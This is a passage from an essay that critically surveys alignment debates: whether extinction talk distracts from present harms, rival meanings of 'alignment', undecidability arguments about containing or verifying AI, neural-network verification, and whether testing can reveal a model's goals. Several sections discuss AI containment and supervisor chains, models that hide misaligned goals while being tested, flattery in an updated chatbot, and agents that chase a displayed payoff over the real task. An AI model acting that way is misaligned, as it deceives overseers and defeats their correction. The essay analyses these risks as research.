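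Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the widespread emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give good reasons for the goals they pursue. Their objection is to how the field chooses its goals, and it too could be correct even if every warning about AGI were sincere.

The claim about effects is easier to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms.

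Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in one year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, so readers who care about motives may want to check these examples, including the bills and the veto, which are public.

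The examples are also weaker than they look because attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, even if attention to both kinds of risk has grown together. Swoboda and colleagues allow for some trade-offs. Someone concerned with present harms may prioritize removing biased and abusive text from training data, which someone concerned with extinction may think achieves nothing.

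An experiment can test what would have happened otherwise, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated various harms on measures that included how capable AI was of causing them and how serious they would be.

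The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second study, one result fit the distraction hypothesis. People who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correcting for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest study.

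This is good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't reduce worry about another. But reading five headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage, and the experiments measured worry, not spending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are what the critics mostly care about. A stronger test would be whether foundations and ministries that began funding work on extinction then spent less on discrimination and privacy.

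An individual philosopher who spends a year on the shutdown problem can't spend that year on bail algorithms, but the same is true of a year spent on Plato. The useful question is therefore how the topics compare, and on this Lazar has a criticism aimed at philosophers in particular. His 2025 essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports the worry that people who think only about the worst outcomes offer no guidance for likelier futures, in which humanity survives but AI changes society irreversibly. Critics said similar things about the ethics of nanotechnology twenty years earlier.

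MINT Lab's *Published by Knight First Amendment Institute* explains that Lazar still wants ethicists to think ahead, but only within a "technological horizon", the set of AI futures that people can meaningfully foresee today. This advice is sensible, but it rules out less each year because AI has advanced much faster than Chalmers expected in 2010.

### One word for several aims

Two definitions of an aligned system can require incompatible behavior. Suppose the owners of a video app set its recommendation system to keep people watching, and at two in the morning a fourteen-year-old boy has just finished his eleventh video, each one angrier than the last. If an aligned system reliably does what its developers intend, it plays him a twelfth. If an aligned system doesn't make harmful social trends worse, it plays something calmer or suggests that he go to bed.

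*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) uses recommendation systems to illustrate a conflict between two ideals, task reliability and social judiciousness. It adds a third, takeover avoidance, which requires that a system not work towards undesirable effects in the world. This third ideal mainly concerns very capable future systems that might escape human control.

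Jha and colleagues argue that the three ideals also have conflicting implications for developers. Language models sometimes make things up, which is known as hallucination. Fixing this would make the models more reliable and reduce the spread of misinformation. But a researcher who fears a takeover might object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation could be better at deceiving its supervisors. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that it would take experiments to find out whether this effect exists and how large it is.

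Part of this conflict comes from their broad definition of task reliability, which counts any shortfall in competence as misalignment. On Christiano's definition, a model that invents a reference while trying to help is intent aligned, and fixing its hallucinations makes it more capable but not more aligned. The dispute is then about whether to make models more capable before anyone knows what they are trying to do. The conflict in the video app case is harder to remove by changing the definition, because what the developers want differs from what the boy's welfare requires.

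Jha and colleagues argue that people who disagree about alignment disagree about facts, not simply about values. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who ignore the possibility must think it unlikely. They accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while losing little task reliability.

The ambiguity can cause practical problems. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment "with human intent" but does not distinguish between the three ideals when it discusses audits. An auditor might therefore spend months testing a system for racial bias when the officials who ordered the audit wanted to know whether the system could copy itself onto other computers.

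In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find a similar confusion about the term "AI safety". Researchers often define it as reducing the harm AI does, but in practice many use it only for work on catastrophes, or for work that uses the methods of safety engineering. The engineering definition would exclude Gabriel's work on values and Thornley's on shutdown.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond with conceptual engineering, which asks what a term should mean, given what people need it for. They want a definition of "AI safety" that explains what the field's central research has in common and helps reduce harm. They conclude that the term should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, from biased loan decisions to war. If funders and governments thought this way, they would have to compare projects on their merits, which is what the more reasonable critics who raise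 the distraction objection want. But the definition leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, because a system can treat people well and still have no right to rule them.

Jha and colleagues want conferences to have separate tracks and reviewers for the different kinds of alignment, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together more. The proposals are compatible up to a point, since researchers can specialize and still collaborate. But Jha and colleagues point to a study showing that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite members of their own group. Separate reviewers would judge papers more expertly, but they might also make that division permanent.

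A more radical criticism is that "solving alignment" doesn't make sense. Philosophers call treating something as the wrong kind of thing a "category mistake". The standard example is Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* argues that researchers are treating a relationship as a puzzle. It considers what an AI might be aligned with, including its users, its maker's shareholders, a democratic majority and objective morality, and finds a serious problem with each. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in response to users' feedback, the model began flattering them, and the company had to withdraw the update even though many users rated it highly. The essay adds that people and AI systems will both keep changing, so alignment, like marriage or raising a child, can't be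 solved once and for all.

One reader replied that a system that was good at managing and renegotiating a relationship could reasonably be called the solution. This seems right. A thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room warm, even though it has to keep adjusting as the weather changes. The essay gives good reasons to think that no one-off fix will be enough, but these don't show that there can't be a solution. Some parts of the problem can even be solved permanently, since Thornley's proof, if it is valid, will remain valid however people's values change.

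The essay also doesn't discuss a consequence of its comparison with parents. Parents can keep adjusting how they raise a child because for years they are stronger and know more, whereas the essay expects AI to be smarter and faster than people. If alignment requires constant correction, it is even more important that AI systems let people correct them, and an agent that resists early on could end the process altogether.

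Only some kinds of confusion are a reason to drop a subject. Chemists gave up on phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, because it did not exist. When they found that people had been confusing heat with temperature, they separated the two and measured both. "Alignment" looks much more like heat than phlogiston. Anyone can see that the video app meets one of the three ideals and fails another, so the ideals are clear enough to work with, and telling them apart is work that philosophers are trained for. Another reader of the forum essay took this view and estimated a 70 per cent chance that AI companies are wrong to treat alignment as purely a machine-learning problem.

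Distinctions can also multiply without being useful. Researchers have already proposed "thick", "collective", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment, and a newcomer could reasonably want fewer terms. A new term is worth having if it changes what somebody does, for instance by getting the European auditor to test for the right thing.

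## Whether a program can be proved safe

Even an auditor who knows exactly what to look for can test an AI system in only some of the situations it will meet. A proof of safety would cover all of them. Several researchers have argued that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe in this way, and most of their arguments start from a result about computer programs that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

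### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, but one that starts at one and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number never does. Other cases are much harder to decide. Mathematicians can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, which means it won't.

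Running a program is an unreliable way to find out whether it will ever stop, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no such procedure exists, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently.

To see why, suppose a programmer has a perfect halting checker and uses it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as input. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If the answer is "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the checker isn't perfect.

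Another company's checker might be right about Contrary, but for any checker, the same trick would produce some program that it gets wrong.

The same reasoning applies to safety. Take any program P and write a new program with two lines:

1. Run P in isolation, where it can do no damage.
2. Switch off the hospital's ventilators.

The computer reaches the second line only if P stops, so the new program is dangerous if P stops and harmless if P runs forever. A perfect safety checker would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

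Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can correctly decide, for every password checker, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

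These results concern checkers that always give an answer and are never wrong. A more cautious checker could answer "safe" only when it has found a proof, and "not proved" otherwise. It would reject some harmless programs, including many that nobody understands, but it would never approve a dangerous one.

### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply Turing's result to the idea of keeping a superintelligence locked up until it is known to be harmless. They imagine a control program that predicts whether the machine would harm people, given the current state of the world as its input, and lets the machine run only if it predicts no harm. They use the two-line program to show that no control program can make this prediction correctly for every machine and every input.

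This result is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be only one. To apply the result to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, that its input may be as complex as the world, and that it can take at least one action that harms people. Predicting what it will do would then require predicting what any program will do. When a journal published the paper in 2021, the Max Planck Society, which employed two of the authors, announced it under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

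Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. The theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but engineers want to know whether the particular program they have written is safe. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has many proofs.

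The reply also addresses the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. A person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle work through any program by hand, but people don't choose those programs at random. CSER argues that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that such an AI could still surpass people at every task they routinely face.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They thought that the methods engineers use to prove programs correct work only for very restricted programs, and that a machine restricted in this way would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change. This objection has some force today, because AI agents already write and run programs as part of ordinary work, and banning this would make them much less useful.

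A time limit would restrict the agent far less than a ban. If an agent may run any program for at most a billion steps, anyone can find out whether the program stops within the limit by running a copy in isolation for that long. The agent loses only the programs that take longer, and a calculation that might take a million years is no use to someone who needs a vaccine by next winter. The time limit removes the obstacle that Turing discovered, though it does not make the agent safe.

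The definition of containment also makes the result look stronger than it is. It requires a control program to block the machine whenever it would do harm and to let it run whenever it wouldn't. A program that always blocks the machine prevents all the harm but fails this definition, and so does a cautious program that sometimes blocks the machine when it would be harmless. The theorem therefore leaves open whether people could prevent all the harm by accepting some unnecessary blocking.

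The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), makes a more qualified claim than the original. The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says this of "total containment". The journal version also says that people can approximate a solution, but that in practice they can at best make the error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful arbitrarily small, never zero. Even that is too strong when applied to a particular machine, since people can always correctly judge a program that prints one line and stops.

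Both versions illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beaver of every size. For programs with five internal states, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that all attempts to prove that about forty candidates never stop had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, even though people solved these individual cases.

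None of this makes a superintelligence easy to predict. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. But it seems too optimistic in suggesting that writing an unpredictable program takes deliberate effort. A program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis has an ordinary purpose, yet mathematicians can't say whether it would ever stop until they settle the hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in their subject.

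### Building from parts that always stop

If no checker can judge every system, developers could limit themselves to building systems that can be checked. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a few components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and each one's construction provides a proof that it has the property.

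An ordinary neural network always stops, because it turns an input into an output by a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If its input is limited to L bits, there are only 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all.

Both conditions matter, and guaranteed stopping is enough only when the number of inputs is also finite. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and prints a dangerous instruction if P has stopped by then. The first program finishes on every input, but whether it ever prints the instruction depends on whether P ever stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every P.

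Melo and colleagues also describe a method that takes less work than trying every input. They imagine a judge, a program that checks whether a proposed output is acceptable for a given input. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. Nobody has to predict what the network will do, because the judge checks each output before it is released. This guarantees that the judge accepts every output the system releases, although a system that often falls back on the harmless one may not be much use.

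The guarantee weakens when a network becomes an agent. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates an end marker. Nothing ensures that it will generate one, so developers cut it off after a set length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, using each answer to decide what to do next. This outer loop may never end, so a judge that waits for the final result may never get one. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps, or a penalty for elapsed time that eventually outweighs any possible reward.

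An agent can do a lot of damage before it stops, so the judge has to inspect individual actions as well as final results. It also has to recognise harm, and the words "cancel policy 4471" alone don't show that a woman is about to lose her health insurance. Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of stopping doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty with the filter is defining the judge.

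### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that the solution fails for a system that can change itself. He accepts that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system by trying every possibility. But a general AI would rewrite its own code, and a certificate for one version would not apply to later versions.

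In his formal version, a self-modification rule takes any program and produces its next version. He proves that, for a wide class of such rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the change would preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. He concludes that a system can be certified to stay safe only if it has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general.

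The theorem is sound, but a toy example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always answers and never answers 13, and suppose each revision adds one to every answer the program gives. A program that always answers 12 is safe today and unsafe after one revision. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem, so no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the next revision preserves its status. But a program that always answers 20 will answer 21 after the first revision, 22 after the second, and so on. Although this program never stops changing, we can prove that it will never answer 13, because its answers only increase.

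Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is therefore another instance of the general-test claim. It covers every program a rule might be applied to, but his conclusion is about the history of a single system. He comes close to saying so when he writes that whether a particular deployed system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question, which no universal theorem can settle in advance. He also accepts that the theorem need not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

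How much it sacrifices is an open question that matters in practice. Companies now change their models by training them. Unlike adding one to every answer, training adjusts billions of numbers at once, and no proof comes with the result. Keeping a proof valid through each change would require developing AI very differently.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that people who can't verify a powerful AI can't solve the problem by having a second AI supervise it. In his view, a weaker supervisor would miss some of what the system does, and one just as powerful would be equally hard to verify. That supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, which would need another, and so on without end.

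This assumes that the supervisor must predict everything the system might do, and that every supervisor also rewrites itself. But developers can leave a supervisor unchanged. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the system if the system has to supply a proof with each proposed action, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The chain of supervisors can then end in a small program that people can examine.

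Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code, and objects that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs were too complicated. This is a real drawback, and part of what he calls a trilemma, in which no verifier can be always right, always able to answer, and fast at once. But people who worry about extinction might well accept some lost opportunities in return for a supervisor they can trust.

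### From unprovable statements to misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues made a more ambitious claim in *PNAS Nexus* in April 2026. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, announces a mathematical proof of "the inevitability of misalignment". If they are right, the problem goes well beyond the lack of a universal checker. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) told the public that the paper shows perfect, guaranteed alignment is impossible for a sufficiently powerful AI.

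The argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. He showed that if a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, there are statements about numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem gives a quick way to see why. If some axioms proved only truths and could settle whether any given program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing their proofs until it reached the one about that program.

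The steps from Gödel to misalignment are in the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*:

1. A sufficiently general AI operates within a formal system strong enough for arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements are unprovable in that system.
3. When the AI meets such a statement, it has to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which leads to unpredictable outcomes.
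4. Nobody can fully control a system whose behaviour is unpredictable, and any second system built to control it has the same limits.
5. Perfect alignment is therefore impossible.

The first step is already a problem, because a language model doesn't derive its answers from axioms, even though it runs on a computer that follows exact rules. It can produce a statement that no axioms prove, or one that is plainly false. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it is unclear why this should limit what the model does.

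The third step fails even for a machine that does reason from axioms, because a rule of thumb can be completely predictable. A machine could follow the rule "if you can't prove within ten seconds that an action is safe, do nothing", and everyone would know what it would do when it met an unprovable statement. It is also unclear how often such statements would matter. The woman's assistant, for example, can leave her health insurance alone without settling an undecidable question about numbers.

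Unpredictable behaviour can also be aligned. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can be confident that they will be legal and that the program will probably win. People choose a good doctor or lawyer partly because they couldn't have worked out the advice themselves. Alignment requires that a system's behaviour stay within acceptable limits, and people can sometimes prove that it will without knowing exactly what the system will do.

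The supplement has a separate argument about whether a language model's answers eventually settle. It describes a model that simulates a program and is designed so that its answers settle only if the program stops. No procedure can decide, for every model of this kind, whether its answers will settle. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend this to "any LLM AI agent" and add that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason. But the proof concerns a family of specially designed models, so it does not show that any particular model is unpredictable. Whether a model's answers settle also has little to do with alignment, since the answers it settles on might be harmful.

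The paper's proposal also conflicts with the claim that Turing's theorem makes steering impossible. It recommends many AI systems with different aims, which would compete, cooperate and restrain one another. Hector Zenil, the senior author, told King's that agents "can be influenced by other agents without central control". If the theorem made steering impossible, it would make such influence impossible too.

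The supplement argues for diversity on the grounds that, if the systems' aims are unrelated, the chance of every system turning harmful falls exponentially as the number of systems grows. If each of ten systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all of them do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent, and a single harmful system could cause a disaster if the others fail to stop it. Models trained on much the same text may also share faults, in which case their chances are not independent.

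The experiment tested how far chatbots change what they say when provoked. The researchers ran ten debates on ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In one set-up, commercial models including GPT-4 and Claude debated with a human expert who argued against human-centred values. In the other, freely available models debated among themselves, and two of them had instructions to be troublemakers. The researchers also gave the models different priorities, such as human welfare or efficiency. Each debate lasted at most 50 comments or 45 minutes, and the researchers analysed 1,029 comments.

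Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues measured changes of opinion with a score that combined a comment's meaning, emotional tone and textual complexity. Opinions rarely changed among the commercial models but often changed among the freely available ones, whose comments also covered a wider range of ideas. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a diverse population of models is more resilient.

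The results could equally support the opposite reading, since a model that accepts a troublemaker's argument might be easier to correct or easier to corrupt. The paper reports that the troublemakers pushed the freely available models towards riskier positions on euthanasia. The comparison is also uneven, because a person provoked the commercial models and other chatbots provoked the rest. Above all, the debates produced only comments and no model could do harm, so the experiment could not show whether the other models would have prevented it. The experiment also could not test the mathematical argument, whose correctness depends on its steps.

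### The cost of checking a finite model

Turing's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and time, which a deployed model doesn't have. The model contains a fixed set of numbers, accepts inputs up to a maximum length, and stops when the software cuts it off. It can therefore have only finitely many conversations, and in principle a computer could check every one against a clear enough standard.

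Checking every possible input is hopeless in practice. Using only 26 letters and the space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Real conversations are much longer. For the models that companies release, the amount of computation needed for checking is a more serious limit than undecidability.

Some methods can check a program without trying every input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks made of a common kind of node, which adds up the numbers it receives and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Each node is either on or off. Once we know which nodes are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But a network with 300 nodes has 2^300 patterns of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

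To prove a network safe, one has to show that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. Anyone given a bad input can confirm it quickly, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as solving a large family of famously difficult problems. Nobody knows a fast method for every problem in the family, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

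Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). For example, it assumed that a bad input would always be short enough to write down, although an input made of real numbers might need endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange showed that if a bad input exists, there is one of manageable length. They also proved that the problem stays just as hard even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output.

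An NP-complete problem can still have many easy cases. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 small networks, each with 300 on-off nodes, from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft about collisions. The method starts with values that may contradict one another and repairs them step by step. It checks a node both on and off only when necessary, and it could ignore many of the nodes. They proved, for instance, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when one is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover every input in the stated range, including those nobody would think to test.

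The method handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and researchers are still extending it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used to recognise images. But language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and Sälzer and Lange note that all known methods of this kind scale badly. A complete proof about everything a leading model might say is therefore far out of reach at present, but better methods, or models designed to be easier to check, could remove this obstacle.

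### What a proof would have to say

Formal verification means proving that a program meets an exact standard. Engineers have used it for train scheduling, and researchers have proved that an entire operating system does what its designers specified. The work has traditionally been slow and expensive because people had to write the proofs, but AI is changing this. If a model can help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer can check, it can presumably help with proofs about software. Nobody has to trust the model, because the computer checks each proof and catches any mistake.

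But mathematicians had known exactly what they wanted to prove since 1859. The aircraft engineers knew too, because a few inequalities on distance, speed and direction can define "close and on a collision course". Nobody has a similar definition for alignment. A proof that an assistant never harms its user would need a specification of harm that applies to the text the assistant produces and the buttons it presses.

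A checker cannot verify a program without a specification, however easy proofs become to produce. People on both sides of the dispute about impossibility pass over this difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that someone has written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists.

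Developers can still specify parts of what they want. They could prove that the software around the woman's assistant never cancels an insurance policy until she has pressed a button to confirm it, or that the assistant cannot alter the program that shuts it down. Such proofs are useful and don't require a theory of human values or an analysis of the model's billions of numbers. They would have kept her from losing her insurance without knowing it, but they would not have stopped the assistant from using a misleading message to persuade her to press the button. Ruling that out would require an exact definition of manipulation, which, as Carlsmith says, nobody has.

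## Whether testing can show that a system has the right goals

Nobody has an exact definition of manipulation, so developers have to test for it by giving an assistant thousands of tasks, including some designed to provoke misbehaviour, and recording what it does. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), published in Scientific American, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that even a record with no misbehaviour cannot show that a system has the right goals, and that alignment is therefore "a fool's errand". The article summarises a longer argument he published in the journal *AI & Society*.

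### Different goals, same record

Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and then to lie whenever lying serves its goals. Both rules produce the same answers before that date. The date passed uneventfully, but that eliminates only one rule. Similar rules with later dates still fit everything observed so far.

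His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model is too complex for anyone to work out from its design what it has learned, so researchers have to infer this from its answers and from activity inside its network.
2. Any finite set of observations that fits a harmless goal also fits endlessly many goals that turn harmful later.
3. Observations that fit two goals equally well give no reason to believe in one rather than the other.
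4. Testing can therefore never show that a model has a harmless goal.
5. Since the harmful goals vastly outnumber the harmless ones, a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

The fourth step is a claim about whether testing can certify that a system has the right goals. The fifth is much stronger, because if it is right, developers should be confident that their model is misaligned no matter how well it has behaved.

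The second premise comes from a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2030, but it is hard to say what justifies this. Goodman argued that we can't justify it by saying "green" is simpler, because simplicity depends on the language. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

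Arvan also draws on a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's writings. Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 57 plus 68, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both operations. The sceptic adds that nothing in her mind determines which one she meant, because she could have meant something equally odd by any instruction she gave herself.

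Kripke's puzzle is deeper than Goodman's, but it matters less for safety. An engineer who knows a pocket calculator's circuits can tell that it will display 125 for 68 + 57, whether or not anything makes it true that the calculator "means" plus. Similarly, people mostly need to know whether a model will lie to them, not which rule its answers express. The puzzle still matters for anyone who defines alignment by what a system is *trying* to do.

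### Evidence and prior plausibility

Arvan's argument would also defeat nearly everything people have learned from experience. All past experience of eating bread fits the hypothesis that bread nourishes people until 2030 and poisons them afterwards, and a doctor's thirty years of good practice fit the hypothesis that she will start harming her patients tomorrow.

This reasoning also defeats Arvan's own remedy. He thinks people can get acceptable behaviour from AI only as they get it from one another, through policing and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But any evidence that AI systems respond to deterrence also fits the hypothesis that they will respond until 2030 and then stop. If that kind of possibility is enough to make testing worthless, policing is worthless for the same reason.

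So something must be wrong with the argument, but philosophers still disagree about how to answer Goodman. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that a real solution has to work against every trick of the same kind, not just "grue". But we can see the mistake in Arvan's third premise without such a solution. Observations that fit two hypotheses equally well leave the odds between them unchanged, rather than making the odds even.

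Suppose that before any testing, a developer thinks a model is either honest, a careless liar that lies in one test out of ten, or a patient liar that stays honest until lying would bring it a large benefit. The model then passes 100 tests.

| | Probability before | Chance of passing all 100 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 100% | about 98% |
| Careless liar | 49% | 0.003% | under 0.01% |
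| Patient liar | 1% | 100% | about 2% |

Testing has raised the probability of honesty from 50 to 98 per cent, which is impossible according to the fourth step of Arvan's argument. But honesty is still fifty times as probable as patient lying, just as it was before the tests, and no number of further tests of the same kind would change that. How far the developer should now trust the model depends on whether 1 per cent was a reasonable initial probability for patient lying.

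The 1 per cent figure can be reasonable however many patient liars one can imagine. The developer can give half of it to lying from 2030, a quarter to lying from 2031, an eighth to lying from 2032 and so on forever, and the total will never exceed 1 per cent. No one could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, because if each had a probability of even one in a million, two million of them would add up to 200 per cent.

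### Whether safe systems have any volume

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, also argues from the rarity of safe systems, but uses geometry. A network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims to prove that the set of points for safe systems has zero volume in this space, just as a line drawn on a page has zero area. A dart thrown at the page at random would never hit the line.

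In the proof, Yao defines a network's safety margin as the distance from its inputs to the boundary where it starts to behave unsafely, and counts the network as safe if this margin is at least some fixed amount. Yao then shows that a small change to a safe network's parameters can reduce the margin, and concludes that unsafe networks lie arbitrarily close to every safe one, so the safe ones can't fill any volume of parameter space.

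Neither conclusion follows. Suppose people in a field are safe if they stay at least ten metres from a cliff. Someone standing at exactly ten metres can step into danger, yet the safe part of the field may cover several acres, and someone at fifteen metres can take a step in any direction and remain safe. The proof assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters, which implies that any network with some margin to spare is surrounded by other safe ones.

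Yao's own simulation also contradicts the claim. It generated 50,000 simple policies at random and counted a policy as safe if its probability of causing a hazard was below 1 per cent. By that standard, 186 policies (0.372 per cent) were safe. If safe policies had zero volume, the expected number would have been zero.

Safe systems might still be extremely rare among large networks, but rarity matters only if developers choose parameters at random. Almost every random setting of a language model's parameters produces gibberish, yet training finds settings that produce good English. Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, some dangerous policy would pass them all. This result is about tests in general, and it gives no reason to think that the model a developer has just tested has such a policy.

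### What training favours

People have good reason to think that emeralds won't turn blue, because an emerald's colour comes from its chemistry, which doesn't depend on the date. For a trained model, the comparable question is what sorts of goals training tends to produce.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes training as a simple procedure that selects for low error and also has built-in leanings, for example towards simple goals, "but not necessarily desirable ones". The leaning towards simple goals makes a model less likely to learn a rule with an arbitrary date in it, such as being honest until 2030, because the date is an extra clause that nothing in training rewards.

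Other bad goals are as simple as honesty. A model whose goal is high ratings will behave well as long as good behaviour earns them. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could see a payoff, such as a balance or a score. The agents then pursued the displayed payoff in areas where they had not been trained, and sacrificed the real task to do so.

A model that hides its goals doesn't need a set date for changing its behaviour either. If it wants something its developers would not allow, and understands that they will retrain it if they find out, it already has a reason to behave during tests. Emeralds have no such motive for staying green until 2030. Arvan makes this point when he says that the best strategy for a system with misaligned goals is to hide them. This is a better argument than his proof, because it gives a reason to take one particular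 hypothesis seriously instead of listing endless possible ones. It makes the developer's 1 per cent look too low for a very capable model, though nobody knows the right figure.

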